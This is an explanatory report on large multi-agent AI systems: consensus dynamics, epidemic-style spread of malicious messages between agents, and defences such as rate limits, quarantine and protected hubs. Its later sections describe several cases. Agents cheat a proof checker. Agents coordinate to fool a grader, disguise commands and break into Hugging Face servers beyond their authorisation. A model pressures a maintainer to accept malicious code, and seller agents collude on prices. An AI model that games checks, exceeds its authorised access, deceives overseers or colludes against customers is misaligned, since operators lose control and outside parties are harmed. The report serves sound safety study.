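A search for security flaws is much easier to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new. With Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. Independent agents, each assigned to one section of the code, found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens. The swarm used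 about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000.

However, this comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per flaw. The swarm seems to have gained mostly from choosing where to search, and its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

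### How 1,000 agents can agree on a letter

Software projects test many skills at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of adding agents. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) reduces coordination to a choice between two meaningless options, the letters "k" and "z". Half the agents start with each letter. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees which letter each of the others currently supports and picks one. It has no memory of earlier steps, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. The researchers also swap the two letters at random so that a model's slight preference for one cannot decide the outcome.

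Let *m* be the difference between the shares of agents that support the two letters. It is 0 if the group is evenly split, 0.2 if 60% support "k" and 1 if everyone does. For every model but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks "k" was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. (It has nothing to do with the β for the spread of errors.) If β is 0, the agent picks at random. If β is 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split picks the more popular letter about 60% of the time, so the majority does not grow. If β is 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time, and a small lead snowballs.

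Physicists use the same rule to describe a ferromagnet. In their simplest model, each atom has a spin that points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. At high temperatures, random motion keeps the spins disordered, but below a critical temperature most of them line up. A higher β corresponds to a lower temperature, and agents can form a lasting majority when β is above 1.

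Full agreement requires a stronger force. Even when every agent supports the same letter, the next one to choose has a probability of about e^(−2β) of picking the other. In a group of 1,000 with a β of 2, about 18 agents would break ranks if each chose once. For the expected number of dissenters among *N* agents to fall below one, β must exceed

½ ln *N*.

De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by analysing random fluctuations around the majority. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

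The force needed for full agreement rises with the size of the group, while the actual force falls for most of the models. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. The time to reach agreement grows with the logarithm of *N* below that size and exponentially above it, so in practice a large group never agrees.

The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is less certain because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its critical size is unknown. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have much larger critical sizes.

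Some of these limits are higher than the 150 to 200 people who, by a common but disputed estimate, can form a stable group without formal rules. The comparison is loose because people in such groups have relationships and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of letters. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. A group of 1,000 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably agree on a letter, but pairs running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed three-quarters of the coding tasks in *CooperBench*.

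### Do newer models still have a critical size?

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and their limits may not apply to current models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine mostly newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. For three of the models, the researchers varied the group size from 20 to 500, and the majority force held steady or rose slightly. This is evidence that the majority force does not always decline as groups grow, but the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the options in the newer one had meanings, such as "cats" and "dogs".

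It is also unclear why the older models had a limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents misread long lists. In its tests, agents recognised a 75–25 majority in groups of every size but had more trouble spotting a narrow majority as the list grew. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks across models or list lengths, which counts against this explanation. Giving agents a tally instead of a list would test it directly. If the critical size then disappeared, the limit would be on reading rather than coordination.

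Agreement can also be a failure if the group settles on the wrong option. When the options have meanings, the model's own preference *h* enters the formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

An agent with a β of 2 and a mild preference for option A (*h* = 0.2) picks A 69% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 17% of the time if 80% of the others support B. A group of such agents can remain stuck on B even though each of them leans towards A. The researchers calculate that this could happen with more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. A stronger majority force helps large groups agree, but it also makes a bad agreement harder to escape.

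Mixed groups may follow their most capable members. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), 12 agents running on a larger model and 12 on a smaller one from the same family had to agree on one of three labels. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's choice. In a mix of three similarly sized models from different families, the models' choices prevailed in 39%, 36% and 25% of cases, not far from chance. Adding many weaker agents to a network may therefore do little to balance the influence of a strong model.

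### Beyond a thousand agents

With up to 1,000 agents, failures grow most clearly when parts of the work depend on one another. As agents are added, edits conflict more often, unchecked errors accumulate, and messages take up more of the budget. Newer models have fewer edit conflicts and pool private information better, and they may no longer have earlier models' limits on reaching simple agreement. There is less reason to expect better models to help when agents compete for something scarce, such as charging slots or bandwidth. Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that smarter agents can make the group worse off in such cases.

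None of these experiments ran more than 1,000 live agents together. The message board Moltbook and the simulator OASIS are far larger, but nobody controlled what Moltbook's agents read. OASIS can simulate a million agents, but that does not show that a million agents could share a codebase or settle a dispute.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents with formulas instead of running a model for each one. The formulas were fitted to measurements of how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer. Classical theory assumes that agents average the opinions they hear, in which case the pattern of links determines how fast they converge. The models often did not average. For example, an agent with 40% confidence that heard from a peer with 60% might move past the peer to 70%, or away from it to 35%.

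In the simulations, the final result depended mainly on each model's own drift and on the wording of messages, while the pattern of links explained almost none of the differences. Even a small drift adds up over many rounds. A population that starts with 20% average confidence in a false claim and gains one percentage point per round would approach certainty after 80 rounds. Populations based on four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims, whatever the structure of their network. The largest of the eight models has only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have, and the simulated agents could not look anything up. The result therefore suggests that repeated discussion without outside evidence is risky, but it does not show how 10,000 capable agents with tools would behave.

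## How do attacks spread between agents, and what contains them?

Errors spread through a network by accident, but an attacker can write a message that gets each agent to pass it on. Such a message can do more damage because it reaches agents that the attacker could not contact directly. It spreads like an infectious disease, and the same mathematics describes both.

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Early in an attack, when almost every agent is still healthy,

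*R* = *c* × *p*,

where *c* is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts before someone stops it, and *p* is the chance that a contacted agent accepts the attack. With 8 contacts and a 0.2 chance of acceptance, *R* is 1.6. Each generation of victims is then 1.6 times as large as the one before, so a single compromised agent leads to about 110 new victims in the tenth generation. If the operator limits each agent to 4 contacts, *R* falls to 0.8 and the attack dies out. On average it compromises five agents in total, counting the first.

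Researchers have found values of *R* above 1 in experiments. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimated *R* from measured acceptance rates and an assumed five contacts per interaction cycle. The estimate was 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5, which accepted 84% of attacks, and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, the most cautious model in the study, which accepted 40%. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected in the first 15 time steps passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These figures depend heavily on how many contacts the researchers allowed, so they are weak evidence about any particular network.

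An average can also hide large differences in how many infections each agent causes. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to the same starting agent. If a few agents cause most of the infections, many attacks die out early, but one that reaches a well-connected agent can spread quickly.

### Why hubs matter

*Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) shows how the pattern of links in a network affects an epidemic. As in the model described earlier for errors in teams of agents, nodes catch the infection from their neighbours, recover and can catch it again. The spreading rate λ is the chance of infection divided by the chance of recovery. If all nodes have about the same number of links, the infection persists when λ is above 1 divided by the average number of links per node.

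The mean degree is misleading when some nodes have far more links than others. A node with 30 links is 15 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a node with 2. The infection therefore reaches hubs early, and each hub passes it on to many others. The threshold becomes

λ_c = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩,

which is the mean degree divided by the mean squared degree. The two networks below have the same mean degree but very different thresholds.

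| Network | Mean degree | Mean squared degree | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents have about 4.8 links | 4.8 | 23.0 | 0.208 |
| 90% have 2 links and 10% have 30 | 4.8 | 93.6 | 0.051 |

An attack with a spreading rate of 0.1 would die out in the first network and persist in the second. The threshold approaches zero as a network grows and its hubs gain more links, although *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* points out that it stays positive in any finite network.

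In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Viruses that established themselves typically infected about one computer in a thousand or fewer. The main types nevertheless had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Hubs are a more plausible explanation for this than a network where every computer has a similar number of links, because there a virus could stay that rare for that long only if its spreading rate were almost exactly at the threshold for sustained spread.

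Changing a network's habits also takes the fewest agents when they occupy its hubs. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had to agree on one of two words. The agents followed choice probabilities that other researchers had extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o. Once every agent used the same word, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to convert the rest was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. In a network whose links were spread more evenly, the shares were 6%, 13% and 15%.

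These committed agents are hard to recognise as attackers because they don't need to compromise other agents. They only have to be well placed and keep making the same choice. The exact percentages may not carry over to richer tasks than choosing a word, but in every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, an attacker needed no more committed agents at hubs than at any other position.

A shared resource can act as a hub too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a swarm of 100 agents that DeepMind set to work on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat the answer checker. The exploit spread through a shared library that showed every successful submission to the whole swarm, and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others later challenged the cheating without being asked.

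### Attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on a model such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a variant of GPT-5. The agents activated every few minutes to post in a forum, message one another and trade goods, and they had accumulated weeks of conversation before the tests.

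In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents in the group. Each agent disclosed its principal's private data and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. The message eventually returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

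Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so *R* was at most 1 and the attack spread much more slowly than it could have. If every agent had forwarded it to two new agents and all had accepted, six hops would have been enough for 127 agents, more than the 100 or so on the platform.

In another attack, the attacker obtained a person's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation without contacting that person's agent. An intermediary agent asked for the information on a false pretext and passed it back. Because the intermediary phrased the request in its own words, the target agent saw only a friendly question from a peer. Spotting the leak would have required following the messages across all three agents.

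Some agents also became more resistant to attack without being told to. One began warning others about suspicious content, and another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language as they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the same norms before they encountered an attack. Protective ideas can spread through the same channels as harmful ones, but Microsoft Research does not measure how much these norms reduced the success of attacks.

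The test group was small and the study describes individual cases, including some on reputation and false corroboration, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Microsoft's accounts also differ on how far the malicious messages spread. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, says they passed through more than 100 agents, whereas the original report counts six in the test group.

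*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides similar evidence. Over two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Among other failures, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Attacks were easier than they should have been because the setup did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. The researchers wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, and did not try to estimate failure rates.

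### Are newer models harder to infect?

In an early simulation with up to a million agents, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that one manipulated image in a single agent's memory could spread to almost the entire population. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, an attack can grow from one agent to a million in 20 rounds. The agents ran on a model that is now very old, and the spread depended heavily on their memory system. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Viruses* that earlier attacks of this type relied on memories that stored incoming text and images exactly, so no agent had to decide to copy anything.

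Papadopoulos and colleagues instead studied ideas that spread only if agents adopt them and pass them on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a coding project while one of them tried to convert the others to a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into its files. The researchers used a language model to refine the messages until they spread well.

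Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Newer models varied widely in susceptibility. In the paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task were easier to infect than busy ones, partly because busy agents got distracted and failed to pass the message on.

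Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. The warning still worked after the researchers tried to refine the messages to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its files.

Agents that had saved the message in the file that loads at the start of every session infected their partner in 55% of meetings, so two meetings per agent would push *R* above 1. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected their partner in only 17% of meetings and would need six meetings each to push *R* above 1. Operators could probably slow such attacks by preventing agents from rewriting their standing instructions, but the evidence is indirect because the agents chose where to save the message.

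Spreading an idea through public posts was harder still. The researchers built a copy of the message board Moltbook, but their usual method failed to produce a message that kept spreading there through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

Anderson agrees that the risks in this study are currently easy to mitigate, but suggests this may partly reflect how hard it is to invent ideas that would spread in a real swarm. He also points to work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on subliminal influence, in which an agent shifts another's preferences through text that appears unrelated to them. A filter would have much more trouble catching this than an open appeal. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they refined their messages mainly on two models and that their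 agents started with little other context.

Resistance to familiar attacks may not extend to unfamiliar ones. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's market simulation, GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to malicious instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Huang and colleagues then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 less predictable negotiating tactics, many based on pretexts so absurd that a person would dismiss them at once.

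A buyer used these tactics on a seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer valued it at $8, so any price in between benefited both. A price below $4 left the seller worse off than no deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash made such a deal in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Without the tactics, GPT-5 never did so in 1,000 negotiations.

At a rate of one loss per 200 negotiations, a shop's agent that negotiates 200 sales a day would average one loss a day. That rate is an average over many tactics, and an attacker could reuse the ones that work. However, the sellers only lost money and did not pass the tactic on. A self-spreading message with the same 0.5% chance of acceptance would keep spreading only if each compromised agent contacted more than 200 others on average. Unlike most people, an agent could easily make that many contacts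 in an hour unless something limits it.

### Limits on contacts and forwarding

Microsoft Research recommends hop limits, rate limits, quarantine and message records, but it did not test any of them as a defence. The evidence for them therefore comes mostly from epidemic models and from experiments with other aims.

A rate limit caps how many agents one agent can contact in a given time. It stops an attack only if someone also stops the compromised agent soon. With 4 contacts a day and a 0.2 chance of acceptance, *R* is 0.8 if an agent stays compromised for one day and 1.6 if for two. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the typical delay between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps, mainly because of how often agents were scheduled to act. Slower turns give operators more time to react, but do not reduce the number of infections unless operators act. On Microsoft's platform,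 the limit on actions ended the attack only after all six agents had disclosed their data.

How much a rate limit disrupts an agent depends on how many partners the agent has. A limit of ten contacts a day would barely affect a buyer's agent that deals with five shops, but a payment agent with 1,050 partners could not work under it. Limiting only new contacts would be less disruptive because it would not restrict contact with existing partners, but an attack could still spread through them.

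A hop limit caps how many times agents can forward a message. If each compromised agent compromises 1.6 others on average (*R* = 1.6), an attack reaches about 5 agents within two hops and 43 within six. But a two-hop limit would also block useful chains. For example, if a buyer's agent asked a shop's agent about delivery and the shop's agent asked its supplier's agent, the supplier's agent could not forward the question to a courier.

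Agents can also easily evade hop limits by accident. In the indirect leak, the intermediary wrote a new message, so a hop counter attached to the original text would have restarted at zero. The counter would have to follow the task instead, but it is often unclear whether a new request belongs to an old task.

### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts off agents that appear compromised until someone has cleaned them up. It has to be fast, because compromised agents can keep spreading the attack until they are cut off. *AgentWorm* modelled a network in which people or automated tools clean up 5% of compromised agents per cycle. Even in its most cautious model, about 95% of the network stayed compromised. If each compromised agent compromises two others per cycle, cleaning up each one after a full cycle still leaves two new ones in its place. To bring *R* below 1, operators would have to catch the average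 compromised agent in less than half a cycle.

Cleaning up agents one at a time can also fail because those still infected reinfect the clean ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect that, once an idea has infected a sizeable share of a network, operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at once. That would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

False alarms make quarantine more disruptive because they isolate healthy agents too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the healthy agents. The operator would quarantine 90 compromised agents and 198 healthy ones. An attacker might also trigger false alarms deliberately, such as to shut a competitor's agents out of a market.

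### Separate subnetworks

Separating agents into groups can limit the damage from an attack even if nobody detects it. If 1,000 agents form ten isolated groups of 100, an attack that starts in one group cannot reach the other 900 agents. The separation also reduces the number of possible direct links between agents from 499,500 to 49,500. Losing those links does little harm if agents mostly work within their groups, but a lot if they need partners elsewhere.

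A few controlled gateways can restore some communication between groups. Suppose an attack compromises every agent in any group it enters, but each compromised group makes only three contacts with other groups, each with a 0.2 chance of being accepted. The reproduction number between groups is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the attack dies out before it reaches most of them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of separation on a small scale. They allowed the infected agent to contact only one teammate, which could contact the rest of the team. The idea it was spreading usually failed to get past that teammate. The test probably overstates the benefit of separation, because the researchers had refined the messages for teams in which the infected agent could reach everyone directly. Links between agents also matter when nobody is attacking. *Contagion Networks* (2026) calculates that three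 evaluator agents would amplify one another's preferences if each were linked directly to the other two, but that their influence on one another would stay limited if they were linked in a chain.

Passaro and colleagues found that, with the model QwQ-32B, agents with only four links each took up to 12 times as long to agree on a word as agents that could all meet one another. With 16 links each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. A network may therefore be able to drop most of its possible links without becoming much slower, as long as each agent keeps more than a few.

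Sparse networks also had a drawback: with most of the models, fewer committed agents were needed to overturn a convention when each agent had four links. With Phi-4 and committed agents placed at random, for example, the median share needed to displace the agents' preferred word fell from 29% to 13%. This is probably because two committed agents make up half the neighbours of an agent with four links. Fewer links can therefore slow the spread of a message between agents but still make it easier for a stubborn minority to prevail.

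Separation also has to cover shared files and websites. If DeepMind had split its swarm into groups that could not message each other but kept the common library, the exploit could still have reached every agent.

### Protected hubs

In theory, protecting hubs is the most efficient measure. In the uneven network described above, making a random 10% of agents immune raises the threshold only from 0.051 to 0.057, while immunising the hubs, the 10% of agents with 30 links, raises it to 1.33. An operator who protected agents at random would have to make 49% of them immune to stop an attack with a spreading rate of 0.1. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reach the same conclusion for networks with extreme hubs, where random immunisation fails even at unrealistically high levels.

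Operators cannot simply remove the hubs, because 86% of the links in that network have a hub on at least one end if links join agents at random. The hubs have to keep working while they check the messages that pass through them. Checking takes time and computation, and may give the hubs' owners access to a great deal of private information. A hub that wrongly rejects honest messages also disrupts far more agents than an ordinary member would.

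The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested would be an easy first step, since it adds only a paragraph to an agent's instructions. But they tested it on pairs of agents, not on the hubs of a large network. A hub would also need protection against attacks that the warning does not describe.

### Message records

Records of each message's sender, recipient and content help operators find an attack's source and decide which agents to quarantine, though they do not stop the attack. They also let operators notice patterns that no single agent can see. Monitoring agents one by one misses attacks divided among several agents, like the GTG-1002 campaign, according to work by Makins and colleagues that Anderson cites.

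Keeping records doesn't interfere with useful messages, so the main drawbacks are storage and privacy. Records are easiest to keep when one company runs the whole network. In the shoe purchase, three firms would have to combine records that contain customers' details and commercial secrets, and the combined records would be an attractive target for attackers. To trace the indirect leak, the records would also have to link the intermediary's request to the instruction that prompted it, even though the two messages were worded differently.

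Any measure that restricts communication can also block warnings. The protective norms on Microsoft's platform spread through its public forum, and the warned agents in *Mind Viruses* cured others by talking to them. An operator that cuts links during an attack should therefore keep a separate channel for security alerts. Agents also need a way to verify who sent an alert, because some agents on Microsoft's platform forwarded fabricated ones to their own principals.

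## When do agents coordinate against their instructions?

Agents can also break their rules together without an attacker to start it, either because the rules keep them from reaching a goal or because they gain more by cooperating with rivals than by competing. The largest known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

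OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and intended each to work alone.

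METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task noticed others using the store and left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

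The agents had soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they were mostly not looking for answers. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They set up joint projects to fool this grader and hoped to learn how it worked from files on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

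On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents found ways to read files on the company's servers and then to run their own code there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were fairly well organised. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. They developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordinators also asked agents that were running out of budget to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the others useful information,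 and several agreed.

In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had tried to hide its actions by making one command look like another. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automated grader, not people. METR cannot rule out having missed better-hidden tampering.

Most agents joined the attack once it was under way. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. Many recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing with the words "peers doing it", which Anderson quotes from a talk by OpenAI's researchers. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

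The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the accounts of motives. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR's team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were analysing.

### What the missing safeguards mean

To measure what its models could do at their best, OpenAI ran the agents without the system prompts, automatic review and classifiers that block hacking requests that it uses in its products. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in everyday use would do something similar. Even in this test,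 most agents never joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

The tendency to coordinate probably generalises better than the hacking. The other 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI also traces the first message board to ordinary training in May, two months before the attack. An agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in the software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. A filter for hacking might well have let such a request through.

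Clearing the board did not stop the behaviour either. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. By July 8, agents had set up two new boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. They may have learned the habit, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed.

OpenAI had a chance to intervene on June 27, when its responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. But the staff on call advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance at the time. On July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

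Agents from another company have behaved similarly. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. Some used GitHub accounts that other instances had created. In the same tests, Mythos 5 tried to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into accepting malicious code.

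These agents did not need to run at the same time, since one could use what another had left behind. Resetting an agent after each run therefore does not isolate it from the next agent if its accounts and files stay online. Anderson considers the coordination in this case less serious than in OpenAI's case, and he does not say how many agents took part.

### When some agents object

By contrast, the 100 DeepMind agents described earlier, which shared a way to cheat on mathematical proofs, could communicate openly. They ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a public board, private messages, a shared library and a channel for complaints. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents were told to produce genuine proofs and warned that the system would reject attempts to get around the checks. The automated checker could not reliably do this, because it tested whether a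 proof ran and avoided certain terms but did not fully test whether it established the intended statement.

The agents correctly solved 37 of the 71 problems before one of them found the loophole. The swarm then "solved" the other 34 in 27 minutes. Import AI reports that 9% of the agents exploited the loophole without hesitation, 5% exploited it after hesitating, and 24% refused and objected. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that the other 62% never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the loophole, 14 cheated and 24 refused.

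The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that agents that objected to the cheating audited suspicious proofs, warned other agents, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes for the checker. Although they outnumbered the cheaters, they could not keep the false proofs out of the results, because the checker determined which proofs counted and they had no power to overrule it.

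DeepMind's researchers recommend giving such swarms graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose together. They also recommend open, monitored channels, arguing that agents denied a legitimate channel are only encouraged to build a hidden one. OpenAI's experience fits this argument, since its agents had no approved channel and built several of their own. But the DeepMind experiment did not test the argument, because it had no comparison swarm without channels. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* rightly calls the work a case study, not a benchmark. The loophole also spread through the open library.

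In one case 37% of the informed agents cheated, and in the other over 90% did. Anderson suggests that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that found it were the ones most willing to join in. DeepMind's agents all had the same channels from the start. The models, tasks and safeguards also differed, so we can't tell from the two figures how much openness matters.

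### High prices without an agreement

Agents can collude without communicating directly. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers prefer the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

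Price matching can keep prices high because it removes the reward for a discount. Suppose four sellers buy a product for $10 per unit and sell it for $20, and 100 customers split evenly among them each round. Each seller serves 25 customers and earns $250. If one cuts its price to $19 and the others match it before any customers switch, it still serves 25 customers but earns only $225. A seller that expects its rivals to match therefore has no reason to cut its price, even if the sellers have made no agreement.

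Discounts are more tempting when rivals can respond only in the next round. A seller that charges slightly less than $20 then gets all 100 customers and earns almost $1,000 once. Suppose the others respond by selling at cost from then on, which ends everyone's profits. If *q* is the chance that another round follows, a seller that keeps its price at $20 earns 250/(1 − *q*) on average. This is at least $1,000 if *q* is 0.75 or more. With *n* sellers, the high price can last if

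*q* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so collusion is harder with more competitors. But agents that change prices many times a day can almost always expect another round, so *q* is close to 1.

A ban on private messages would not prevent this kind of collusion, and a monitor that searched the agents' messages for an agreement would find none. Hiding rivals' prices would make them harder to match, but would also make offers harder for customers to compare.

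It is unclear how much harm agents would do in a real market. Anthropic does not report how far prices rose, and its sellers had identical costs, which makes it easy to settle on a common price. The agents had also been told to maximise profit, so the experiment shows how agents can harm customers while following instructions, whereas OpenAI's and DeepMind's agents broke explicit rules.

### Why did the agents work together?

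At least four explanations fit the Hugging Face attack, and several may be true at once.

Training may have taught the agents to take orders from one another. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated in most settings, but lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of cases. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, played an important role in making them defer to others. One agent in METR's transcripts considered ruining its own task because "We should obey collective." However, METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and found that only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

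Shared incentives explain more of the recruitment. In the same sample, 97 agents wanted information about the grader or access to it, and a general way to fool it would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Incentives can also explain some of the sacrifices. Many agents had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and assumed they would fail anyway. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But some agents arranged to send information to the board after their runs ended, when it could no longer help them. METR found that 21 of the 100 agents wanted to help their peers or the group.

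Similarity made it easier for the agents to work together. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and they often understood terse messages that seemed to need much more context. Two agents independently came up with the idea of a personal mailbox within about five hours. But similarity does not explain why they wanted to cooperate, since Anthropic's near-identical agents all defected in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

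Imitation is the hardest explanation to isolate. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The others may have been following the crowd, but the confirmation also showed that the attack was working, which would have attracted an agent that did not care what its peers did. The 5% of DeepMind's agents that hesitated before cheating are better evidence of peer influence because they already knew about the loophole and had held back, though they may have been reacting to the shrinking number of unsolved problems.

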